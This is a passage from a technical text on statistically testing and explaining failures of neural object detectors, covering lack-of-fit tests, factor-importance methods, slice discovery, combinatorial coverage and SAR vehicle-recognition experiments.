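If a fitted curve misses a gun's cell averages by more than the scatter of repeated shots can explain, the equation is wrong. For hits and misses, analysts usually compare predicted and observed counts. Suppose the equation predicts 80% in a cell with 20 trucks and the detector finds 12. The expected number is 16 and the variance is 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the cell adds (12 − 16)²/3.2 = 5 to a total called Pearson's statistic. If the equation is right, the total over all cells should be close to the number of cells minus the number of fitted coefficients.

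The repeated trials in this calculation must be different images from the same cell. If a tester runs the same picture of a missed truck through the detector 20 times, the result is 0 out of 20, and the cell contributes (0 − 16)²/3.2 = 80. This greatly overstates the evidence against the equation, because the tester has observed only one miss. Images that share a background also make the total too large, by roughly the design effect.

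Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, explain that Pearson's test does not work when a factor is continuous, because hardly any two images have the same range in metres. The common solution, which Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed in 1980, is to sort the images into groups and compare predicted with actual detections in each group. But if the equation overestimates the chance of detection for some images in a group and underestimates it for others, the errors cancel.

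Zhang and colleagues therefore split the data. They fit the model on the first part, search that part for the groups in which the model predicts worst, and then check those groups on the second part. The groups can be defined by a variable that the model omits, so a tester could find out whether an equation in range and time of day fails in one particular wood. Most of the data must go into the first part, because otherwise chance errors from fitting the model to too little data would look like lack of fit.

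A lack-of-fit test checks whether the equation gets the averages right, so passing it cannot show that the factors predict which images fail. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if the true probability is 0.5 for every case, even a perfectly correct model predicts no better than a coin toss.

### Cracks in steel bridges

Engineers who inspect structures already use equations of this kind, which relate the chance of finding a crack to its length. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted one to a Faster R-CNN that looks for fatigue cracks in photographs. They needed cracks of known length, and found 239 images in which inspectors had marked the length on the steel. At a very low confidence threshold of 0.01, the detector missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. With the length a in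 millimetres, the fitted curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858 log a

It gives a detection probability of 52% for a crack of 10 mm, 81% for 50 mm and 95% for 300 mm. Up to about 150 mm, these probabilities are higher than those on two published curves for human inspectors. However, the images contain only cracks that an inspector had already found, and the inspector's marks may have helped the network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones.

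The curve assigns the same probability to every crack of a given length, although the photographers stood anywhere from half a metre to five metres away. Kompanets and colleagues therefore added the resolution r, in pixels per millimetre:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −3.446 + 0.881 log a + 1.058 log r

They also fitted a separate length curve to each of four resolution bands. The table compares the two approaches. The single curve gives 66% for a 20 mm crack and 89% for a 100 mm crack at every resolution.

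| Resolution (pixels per mm) | 20 mm crack, one equation | 20 mm crack, separate curves | 100 mm crack, one equation | 100 mm crack, separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 56% | 74% | 81% |
| 3 | 59% | 63% | 85% | 87% |
| 17 | 90% | 62% | 97% | 94% |

The coefficients of length and resolution are nearly equal, so the prediction depends mostly on their product, the length of the crack in pixels. This is again a measure of pixels on target, here found in data on a neural detector. For example, a 100 mm crack at 1.5 pixels per millimetre and a 50 mm crack at 3 pixels per millimetre both span 150 pixels, and the equation gives 74% for the first and 76% for the second.

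The table also shows signs of lack of fit. The equation assumes that length has the same effect at every resolution, but the slopes of the separate curves rise from 0.45 in the coarsest band to 1.39 in the finest. For short cracks in sharp images, the single equation and the separate curves differ by 28 points. Part of this difference is artificial, because the finest band runs from 4 to 30 pixels per millimetre and most of its images are probably well below the midpoint of 17. The software also resizes every photograph to 1,500 pixels on its longer side, so the network often receives a different resolution from the one recorded. Kompanets and colleagues report no lack-of-fit test. They kept the single equation because its mean squared error was only slightly higher than that of the separate curves (0.101 against 0.097).

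The share of variance that the equation leaves unexplained is its error, 0.101, divided by the total variance of the hits and misses. For the 239 original images, the total variance is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the error evidently comes from a larger set that includes shrunken copies of each image, on which the detector misses more cracks. If it missed between 15% and 25% of the cracks in that set, the equation leaves between 54% and 79% of the variance unexplained.

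### Fifteen factors and 36,000 objects

In logistic regression, the analyst has to choose the interaction terms, but a random forest learns interactions from the data. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts objects by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is more than 30 metres away.

Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, ran three detectors on photographs from nuScenes, a dataset recorded on drives through Boston and Singapore. They described every vehicle, pedestrian and animal by 15 factors, including its size in the image, its distance, how much of it was hidden, the time of day and rain. For each detector, they trained a random forest on 90,000 objects to predict from these factors alone whether the detector would find an object. The forests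 were right 81% to 85% of the time on 36,000 other objects.

RetinaNet, one of the detectors, found 69% of the objects, so always guessing "found" would be right 69% of the time. The forest was right 83% of the time. RetinaNet missed 72% of the objects the forest predicted it would miss and 12% of those the forest predicted it would find. These yes-or-no predictions explain about 35% of the variance in whether RetinaNet found an object, though the forest's probabilities might explain somewhat more.

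This predicts individual failures far better than any single label in ImageNet-X can. But Ponn and colleagues go too far in saying it proves that a detection result can generally be traced back to such factors, because the forest predicted a detection for 27% of the objects that RetinaNet missed. They acknowledge that their list of factors is incomplete and cannot explain the effect of changing a few pixels.

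An operational test plan would include few of the most useful factors. Size in the image had the largest effect on recall, which rose from zero for the smallest objects to almost 90%, then fell for objects that filled the frame. Recall was about 20 points lower for objects seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. In the random forest, occlusion and the exact type of object had the most weight, and rain had the least.

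The accuracy may also be somewhat inflated because Ponn and colleagues divided the data by image. Each drive lasts 20 seconds and they used about one frame per second, so the same parked car can appear in both the training and test images, with nearly the same size, angle and time of day. Dividing by drive would have been a stricter test.

Face recognition researchers had the same difficulty in the 2000s, because their collections contained many photographs of each person. J. Ross Beveridge, Geof Givens, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues modelled whether an algorithm correctly matched two photographs of the same person, using factors such as age, expression and focus. They added a random term for each person to the logistic regression, since some people are harder to recognize than others whatever the conditions. The effects of the factors were large but differed between algorithms. Those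 algorithms predate deep networks, but the method would suit detector trials, where a random term for each wood would account for the similarity between passes over it.

### Rankings that depend on the method

Random forests have no coefficients, so analysts rank factors by their Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value for one object is the average change in the prediction when the factor is added to the model, over all the orders in which the factors could be added. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compares this ranking with two simpler ones that take each factor separately. Kendall's tau measures whether detections become steadily more or less common as the factor increases, and mutual information also detects relationships that rise and fall. The paper studies how three lidar and three camera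 detectors missed pedestrians in nuScenes.

According to all three methods, camera misses depended mainly on distance, apparent size and occlusion. For lidar, the pedestrian's posture and speed mattered more, and people standing, sitting or lying down were harder to detect than people walking. Adding up the effects over all factors changed the ranking for one lidar detector, PointPillars. The simpler methods ranked posture, speed and occlusion near the top, but the forest ranked the pedestrian's length first, followed by distance and location. Kuznietsov and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that several models can predict equally well while weighting factors differently. They do not report how accurate their forests were, so readers cannot tell how much the factors left unexplained.

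Wind direction also had a moderate influence on PointPillars, which is hard to explain physically. The weather data came from the nearest weather station and stayed constant within each 20-second drive, and the test set had only 150 drives. A particular wind direction may therefore just identify a few streets where the detector performed badly. Weather had little effect overall in this study, but the data contained hardly any bad weather. Visibility was never below 6.3 kilometres, and the temperature was never below 21.7 °C.

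### When snow seemed to help

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) studied much worse weather. They tested five lidar detectors of different designs on two collections of winter drives. WADS-3D, from northern Michigan, has 4,100 labelled frames containing 30,104 cars. CADC, from Canada, has 7,000 frames from a lidar with half as many laser channels. The detectors tested on WADS-3D had been trained only on clear-weather data, while those tested on CADC were also trained on half of its frames.

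They measured snowfall by counting the lidar points that a filter identified as reflections from snowflakes, rather than using a label such as "heavy snow". In WADS-3D, the count ranged from 764 to 19,386 per frame. They then sorted the frames into bins of increasing snowfall, with similar numbers of cars in each bin.

Average precision (AP) rose with snowfall for all five detectors on both collections. This contradicts simulations, which usually find that detection gets steadily worse as snow thickens. To test whether the falling snow itself was responsible, Yang and Bos deleted the snowflake points and ran the detectors again. On WADS-3D, this improved AP by an average of 6.7%, so the flakes had hurt detection, but AP still rose with snowfall. On CADC, deleting them made almost no difference. The rising scores came from fewer missed cars, not fewer false alarms.

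Yang and Bos then applied the three ranking methods that Kuznietsov and colleagues had used. On WADS-3D, the number of lidar points on a car and its distance together accounted for 40% to 50% of the importance in the random forests, while snowfall had an importance below 0.03. On CADC, the number of points accounted for about 55% and the brightness of the reflections for 18%. Cars had more points in heavier snowfall, with a correlation between snowfall bin and average points per car of 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. Distance showed no significant trend with snowfall on WADS-3D.

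They attribute this to snow settling on cars, which makes them slightly larger and covers their shiny paint with a rough white surface. Shiny paint reflects much of a slanting laser beam away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters the light in all directions. They cite their own controlled measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles, which found both effects. Some snowflakes close to a car may also count as points on it. Simulations have generally missed the effects of settled snow because they add flakes to the air but leave the cars clean.

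A tester who used "snowfall" as a factor would have concluded that these detectors cope well with snow, or even work best in it. That conclusion could be dangerously wrong for a truck that has just left a heated garage, which would have flakes in front of it but no snow on its roof. "Snowfall" combines the harmful influence of the flakes with the helpful influence of snow on the roof, and the average effect depends on how often the two occur together in the test. The number of points on the car is a better factor because it is closer to what the network receives.

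The correlation of 0.82 exaggerates how closely the two are linked, because it compares averages over what appear to be only ten bins, and individual cars vary far more. The snowiest drives may also have passed through streets where cars were easier to see for some other reason. The number of points on a car does not determine whether it is detected. Its rank correlation with detection was about 0.3, which on the usual version of Kendall's tau means that a detected car has more points than a missed one roughly seven or eight times in ten, compared with five by chance. Yang and Bos give no accuracy for their forests, so how much the forests leave unexplained is unknown.

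A mission planner cannot set the number of lidar points on a car, so the planner would need one equation that predicts the number of points from range, sensor and weather, and a second that predicts detection from the number of points. Fitting the two separately helps because the first depends mostly on physics and should stay the same when a contractor retrains the network.

### Factors in the training data

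All the factors so far describe the test images, but the training images also affect the errors. In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) used a designed experiment to vary the shares of three classes in the training data. They tested seven mixtures, ranging from 98% of one class to equal thirds, with two algorithms (a CNN and a method that uses decision trees) on two datasets. This made 28 runs, each repeated three times.

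Repetition works here because each repeat trained a new model on a new random sample of examples, so the results varied by chance. The data were measurements of gene activity arranged as grids, not photographs. The score was the AUC for telling each class from the others, averaged over the three classes.

The fitted equation has 13 coefficients, covering the class shares, the algorithm, the data set and their interactions. For one data set, with equal numbers of each class in the test, it predicts that the CNN will score 0.46 when 98% of the training data is class one, 0.81 when the three classes have equal shares, and 0.86 when 98% is class three. Equal shares were usually best for the other combinations of algorithm and data set. Lian and colleagues do not report the residual variation directly, but their standard errors imply that runs typically differed from the equation's predictions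 by about 0.04, so a short equation described the average scores well.

The class mix mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which changed the score by about 0.13 on average. Operational testers rarely know the mix of vehicle types that a contractor trained on, and varying it would be expensive because each mixture requires a newly trained network. This design has 2^k − 1 mixtures for k classes, which is 7 for three classes but 4,095 for twelve vehicle types. *Do-AIQ* (2022) also notes that the usual methods for constructing mixture designs are not suitable when there are many classes.

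### Whether the equation survives retraining

D'Amour and colleagues studied how networks differ when developers retrain them and change only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that determines the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These networks may still differ widely on stress tests, which use images that the ordinary test set does not cover, such as corrupted photographs. The researchers found such differences in every field they examined, including computer vision and medical imaging.

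A fitted equation is therefore more likely to go out of date for unfamiliar conditions than for familiar ones. Suppose that 5% of a contractor's images were taken at night. If one version of a detector finds 70% of vehicles at night and the next finds 50%, their overall scores differ by only one point, which is easy to miss. The coefficient for night would be badly out of date, although the one for range by day might have hardly changed.

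Some weaknesses persist when the seed changes. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong cue helps predict the training labels, as with the ink marks on skin lesions. Training on those images favors using the marks whatever the seed, so an equation that includes them should still hold after retraining. The weaknesses that 2,200 networks shared on ImageNet may be of this kind.

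New training data can change the results much more than a new seed. Ponn and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN's recall rose from 46% to 67% after extra training on nuScenes images. In the snow study, the number of lidar points was the most important factor for both groups of detectors, but the brightness of the reflections mattered only for those with extra training on CADC. The sensors also differed, so the extra training may not be the only cause.

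Testers can treat retraining as a source of chance variation. If a contractor trains the same network five times with different seeds and the testers fit the equation to each, the spread of the coefficients shows which effects come from the training procedure and which are specific to one network. However, the fielded system contains only one of the five. After each update, testers can run the new network on stored images from earlier trials and use a grouped lack-of-fit test to check whether the old equation still predicts its detections. This check requires no new flights, but it covers only the places in those images and is valid only if the contractor has not trained on them.

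## Methods that search for factors nobody listed

A regression equation can use only the factors that somebody recorded. If tarpaulins matter and nobody noted which trucks had them, a lack-of-fit test may show that the equation is missing something, but not what. Some researchers therefore start from the errors and look for what they have in common. They call a group of images that share a property a "slice", and the search for slices on which a network does badly "slice discovery". A discovered slice can become a new factor, so this work bears on the claim that factors predict which images fail. Other researchers measure which combinations of known factors a data set lacks. Their work bears more on whether results carry over to new conditions.

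### From errors to a description

Slice discovery usually takes four steps:

1. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists.
2. An algorithm looks for groups of nearby embeddings that contain many errors.
3. A person or a program describes in words what the images in each group share, such as "trucks beside sheds".
4. Testers find other images that match the description and check whether the network really does worse on them.

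d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, took the embeddings from the last layer of the network under test. Their method places a sphere among the embeddings and gives each image a weight, which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The program adjusts the sphere's centre and τ, which sets its size, to maximize the weighted average error. Without a constraint, the sphere would shrink to the single worst image, so for image data the weights must add up to at least 2% of the number of images. To find another group, the program discounts the errors already inside the sphere and searches again.

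When d'Eon and colleagues tested the method on a network that guesses gender from faces, it found separate groups of side views, young children and shadowed faces, although it had no labels for any of these. The results for chest X-rays were more ambiguous. They acknowledge that a search like this can reveal systematic errors but cannot show that there are none.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from networks like CLIP, which place pictures and text in the same space, so the program can write the description itself. It averages the embeddings of a group of pictures, subtracts the average for the object class, and picks the phrase closest to the result. For a group of trucks in snow, subtracting the "truck" average should leave something close to "snow". The method needs only the tested network's outputs, so testers could use it on a contractor's network without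 access to its internals, whereas the sphere search needs the last layer.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried Domino on 1,235 test cases, each with a known weakness, such as a kind of image that was rare in training. Domino found the weak group in 36% of the cases, even though each weakness had a name. On everyday photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. They warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

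### Whether people describe the groups correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested the third step on 15 computer science students. They trained a small network to identify the objects in COCO photographs. Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, collected groups of photographs in which the network often missed an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. For comparison, other groups were random samples of the network's misses. The students looked at 20 photographs from each group and wrote down where they thought the network did badly.

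The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check, and 51% of those were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random misses. Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant.

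Descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two methods' groups. This is because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks everywhere, including 1,800 of the 2,000 trucks parked beside sheds. An algorithm can easily pick 20 of the 200 misses, and an analyst who sees 20 missed trucks beside sheds will conclude that the sheds cause the misses. The ranking of ObjectNet's settings was misleading for the same reason.

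Three students saw each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups found by the two methods, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. Analysts who know military vehicles might agree more often, but nobody in this study had that expertise. Testers should treat a description as a hypothesis until they have checked it on images the algorithm did not choose.

### GH-ESD: descriptions first, then objects

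Most of these methods evaluate whole images, but a detector can find nine trucks in a picture and miss the tenth. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, therefore evaluates each object separately. It also writes the descriptions before looking for groups.

A large language model first lists conditions in which a detector might fail at a given task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then captions parts of some sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses. To connect a hypothesis to particular objects, which the researchers call grounding, they give the vision-language model the coordinates of a box and ask whether the region matches. The boxes contain correct detections, missed objects and false alarms. The matching score is

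score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

where y and n are the model's internal values for answering "yes" and "no".

If a hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the score rises. The program sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits straight lines to the errors in a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test is lenient, since a window may hold as few as five objects and the steepest of many lines will often pass by chance. But a stricter test based on rank correlation did about as well, with an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the lenient one.

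To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the errors of several networks on over 12,000 photographs and defined 21 kinds of detection error. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which objects belonged to each kind. The main measure is, of the ten objects that best match a hypothesis, the share that belong to the corresponding kind of error.

| Method | How it describes errors | Share correct in the top ten |
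|---|---|---|
| FACTS | Groups of whole-image embeddings | 0.28 |
| HiBug | A prepared list of 26 attributes | 0.31 |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of automatically generated tags | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD | Sentences matched to single objects | 0.73 |

GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64).

The researchers drew up the HiBug list with ChatGPT for this comparison, and it is the closest thing in the study to a test plan's factor list. It includes time of day, distance, vehicle type, viewing angle, lighting, sharpness, how much of the object is hidden, and how closely the object's colour matches the background. It has no entry for weather, and its nearest equivalent to terrain is background clutter. Its low score is weak evidence against lists in general, because HiBug was designed for whole images and the researchers had to adapt it.

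A more basic problem is that testing many combinations can lead to many false findings. HiBug2 generated 3,666 combinations of tags, whereas GH-ESD generated 102 hypotheses. If testers checked 3,666 harmless combinations at the usual 5% risk of a false finding, about 183 would look like real weaknesses. Some errors also don't fit a list of levels. In one of the 21 kinds, the detector mistakes a dumpster for a truck, and no combination of truck type, range and lighting describes a dumpster.

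The most useful result for planners is that hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, while those from the images scored 0.21. Most of the success therefore came from ideas the model could produce before seeing a picture. Testers could put such ideas into a plan in advance, as safety engineers do with hazard checklists for automated driving.

The description attached to a group can still be wrong. One of the 21 kinds is a missed person inside a car, and the closest hypothesis was "out of focus person". Nine of that hypothesis's ten best matches belonged to the right kind, but a tester who relied on the description would collect blurred pictures instead of pictures of people in cars.

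The benchmark is also easier than real use, because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the 21 kinds of error with the correct answer, leaving no other weaknesses to find. This may explain why GH-ESD rejected the hypothesis "very distant cars" for lack of a consistent trend, although Ponn and colleagues found that apparent size had the largest effect on recall. If the test used the altered predictions, the replacement had probably removed many misses of distant cars.

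Zhang and colleagues also used a discovered group, pictures of bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Ordinary extra training on bicycle images raised its AP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and training that gave more weight to the discovered group raised it to 33.6. But the second run also used a learning rate five times higher, so the added weight may not explain all of the larger gain.

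### Covering every pair of conditions

Slice discovery cannot find a weakness in conditions that are missing from the images. If a collection has no trucks in snow, no grouping of the detector's errors will show that it misses them. Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps by counting the combinations of factor levels that appear in the data.

The idea comes from software testing, where most faults depend on only two to four conditions at once, according to Cody and Freeman's *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023). In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue that the usual check on critical software, whether the tests have exercised every part of the code, reveals little about how a neural network responds to rare inputs. They add that accidents tend to involve several conditions together, such as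 a white truck against a bright sky.

With ten factors at three levels each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. There are only 45 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 pairs of levels. One test covers 45 of these pairs, and 15 well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 405. Taking three factors at a time gives 3,240 combinations of levels to cover, still far fewer than the number of cells.

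A covering set of tests can find a bad combination without measuring it well. In the invented drone test, four of the eight cells cover all twelve pairs:

| Range | Time | Terrain | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Day | Open | 96% |
| Short | Night | Woodland | 86% |
| Long | Day | Woodland | 80% |
| Long | Night | Open | 62% |

The last row shows that long range at night is a problem. But the woodland cells average 83% and the open cells 79%, so woodland seems to raise detection by 4 points when it actually lowers it by 6. This happens because the only cell that combines long range with night is on open ground, and that combination lowers the open-ground average. This weakness is behind Gilmore's view that such designs are better for finding faults than for describing performance.

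One trial per pair of settings is also too few to test a detector. A software fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever they occur together, but a detector that finds 62% of vehicles in a cell will probably find the vehicle in a single trial.

### What coverage has predicted

The full set of possible combinations includes many that never occur, so researchers now compare one data set with another. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*:

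set difference of B from A = pairs that appear in B but not in A / pairs that appear in B

If B is a set of field images and A the contractor's training images, a value of 0 means that training included every pair seen in the field, and 1 means that it included none. The testers need the training images or a record of their factors, but not the network. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarizes the 2021 result as showing that a data set with greater coverage leads to a better model. The Pentagon's DOT&E sponsored a research programme on testing systems that learn, led by Freeman, a member of this group, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023).

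*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest experiment on images. The researchers trained a CNN on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and its "region". To assign the region, they used a second network, trained on upright digits, to place each image on a map that they had divided into 25 squares. The region was the square where the image landed.

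| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training | Accuracy, images with no new pair | Accuracy, images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images that contained a pair absent from training, so coverage can identify harder images. But most of its errors were on images without such a pair. At 45°, these made up 83% of the images and about three quarters of the errors, and the network misread half of them.

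A tester would naturally measure the share of pairs in the new data that training lacked, but this share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs that the new data lacked, rose steadily as accuracy fell, which shows that the rotated images were crowding into fewer parts of the map. That is a useful warning sign, but it is harder to connect to any particular condition.

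The result also depended on the region factor. The other three factors hardly change when a digit is rotated, and without region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. They added it because they knew the images would be rotated and needed a factor that would change with rotation. An operational tester seldom knows in advance what will change. Coverage measured only by terrain, range and time of day could be complete for a new theatre while the network fails there for some other reason.

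Cody and Freeman then tested coverage on six small tables of data, such as measurements of wine and rice grains. They compared the training data with the examples a model had classified correctly, and separately with those it had misclassified. The misclassified examples nearly always lacked more of the combinations found in the training data, which they took as evidence that coverage can predict error.

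Much of this difference may come from the sizes of the two groups. With one model on the rice data, only about 61 of 762 test examples were misclassified, and 61 examples will contain fewer combinations than the 701 classified correctly, whatever the reason for the errors. The only model with almost no difference had 48% accuracy, so its two groups were about the same size. The difference also grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. Comparing equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified examples would show whether it is.

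A data set that covers every pair may still have thousands of images for some pairs and a handful for others. A pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), which also used classical algorithms and one data set, found that this imbalance can raise or lower performance and that adding more data may not remove its effect.

### After the factor is found

When testers discover a factor from errors, the trial that revealed it is a poor guide to how much the factor matters. Nobody planned or randomized the factor's levels, and the search favoured whatever looked worst in that sample. Splitting the data, as in the grouped lack-of-fit test, reduces this selection bias if the two parts come from different sites.

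The factor may also apply to only one network. D'Eon and colleagues search for a spherical region in one network's last layer, and after retraining, the same position corresponds to different inputs. A description in words is easier to reuse with a new version. Some descriptions probably still hold, since 2,200 networks shared weaknesses on ImageNet-X's sixteen factors, and testers can check them on stored images.

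If testers learn that the detector misses trucks under tarpaulins, they can cover a random half of the trucks in the next trial and measure the effect properly. But the next trial may not happen until the system is in use, and its crews need the warning before then.

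## Evidence from military target recognition

In the 1990s, American researchers who wanted computers to recognize vehicles in radar images listed the conditions that might matter, collected images in which many of those conditions varied, and measured accuracy under each. Slice discovery works in the opposite direction, from a network's errors back to a factor. Researchers still use the 1990s data, and now run neural networks on it.

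### Conditions of the target, the sensor and the environment

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes received by a moving aircraft into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds or identifies vehicles in these pictures. The field calls anything that may affect its performance an operating condition. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross sort the conditions in the main public data set into three groups.

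| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Target | Type, class and size of vehicle; the individual vehicle; version; added equipment; movable parts; how common each target is |
| Sensor | Depression angle; artificial noise |
| Environment | Which of two collections the image belongs to |

The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks. Versions are models of the same vehicle, such as different T-72 tanks. A configuration change adds equipment such as fuel barrels or reactive armour, and an articulation change moves a part, for example by turning the turret or opening a hatch.

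The data set is MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. A Sandia National Laboratories radar collected it near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. It has 17,096 small target images, covering 23 individual objects of 11 kinds at depression angles of 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°.

The list describes the target in detail but has only one entry for the environment, the collection. Wise and colleagues assumed that it was not significant and ignored it when they divided the images into test missions. Some conditions also changed together. All the 30° and 45° images come from Florida, so the data cannot show whether a steep angle does more harm at one site than at the other. Judging by the published counts, vehicles with moved parts also appear to have been imaged in different scenes from the same vehicles in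 their normal state, which would confound the effect of articulation with that of the ground.

Unlike most test plans, the scheme also covers false alarms. Wise and colleagues took 1,160 places that a simple detector had flagged in images without vehicles and sorted them into six kinds, including single man-made objects, trees and rocks, fence lines, and open grass. A tester can therefore treat the source of false alarms as a factor, with these kinds as its levels.

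Engineers drew up these conditions for software unlike neural networks. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explain that the programme favoured algorithms that predict how a vehicle would look under assumed conditions. Algorithms that compare an image with stored measurements can handle only the situations they have stored. A neural network trained on measured images is closer to the second kind. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, later added the algorithm's training as a fourth group of conditions, alongside target, sensor and environment.

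### Accuracy under standard and extended conditions

In the standard operating condition, a network learns ten types of vehicle from images at 17° and is tested on the same types at 15°. Deep networks score about 99%. An extended operating condition adds another difference between the training and test images. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) groups these differences under the same three headings, with scene and partial occlusion of the vehicle under environment. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still uses the standard and extended tests.

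The most common extended test changes the depression angle. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found that recognition methods trained at 17° averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. These tests use only three vehicle types, so guessing would score 33%. The network in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) scored above 94% on four types at 30°, and the paper reports strong results on new versions and configurations. According to the survey, the extended tests that researchers cite most do not include articulation.

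A factor list works well on these figures. Small changes of angle do little harm, large ones do more, and a tester could fit a curve to the results. But that curve is specific to this collection. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the angle test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained a modern CNN on each of the 14 possible sets of one to three angles, always with 230 images of each vehicle, and tested it on the angles left out.

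Networks trained at one angle were 83% to 89% accurate on new images at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. A 15° change therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while a 13° change on MSTAR had almost no effect. Shaya's network had to distinguish 40 vehicles instead of three, with few images of each. The effect of a factor depends on the number of easily confused alternatives, as it did for soldiers trying to identify a T-72.

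Shaya's results only partly support his conclusion that accuracy depends largely on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. For the same 15° gap, networks trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, while networks trained at 45° scored 42% at 60°. The size of the gap accounts for about half of the variance between his 28 results, and most of the rest comes from some test angles being harder than others, especially 60°. An equation that included both the gap and the test angle would fit well.

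Such an equation would still be a poor predictor of whether the answer for a single image is right. If the 28 combinations were equally common, knowing which one an image came from would explain only about 8% of the variance in right and wrong answers.

Unlike the factors on an ordinary test plan, the gap depends on both the test image and the training set. A tester who records that the aircraft looked down at 60° cannot predict much without knowing which angles the contractor used for training. Once those are known, the gap is easy to use, since the aircraft's viewing angle is always available. Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to a human analyst when the gap is large for any candidate vehicle.

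### Gaps in part of the library

An army usually has images of its own vehicles from every angle but of enemy vehicles from only a few. Shaya simulated this by training the network on images of 30 vehicles at both 15° and 60° and of ten others only at 15°, with the same number of images for every vehicle. He then tested the network at 60°.

The network correctly identified the ten incompletely covered vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had seen no vehicles at 60°. It assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the 30 vehicles it had seen from that angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guesses. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of a 60° image as evidence for the vehicles it has seen at 60°. With a gap of 15°, the same experiment lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

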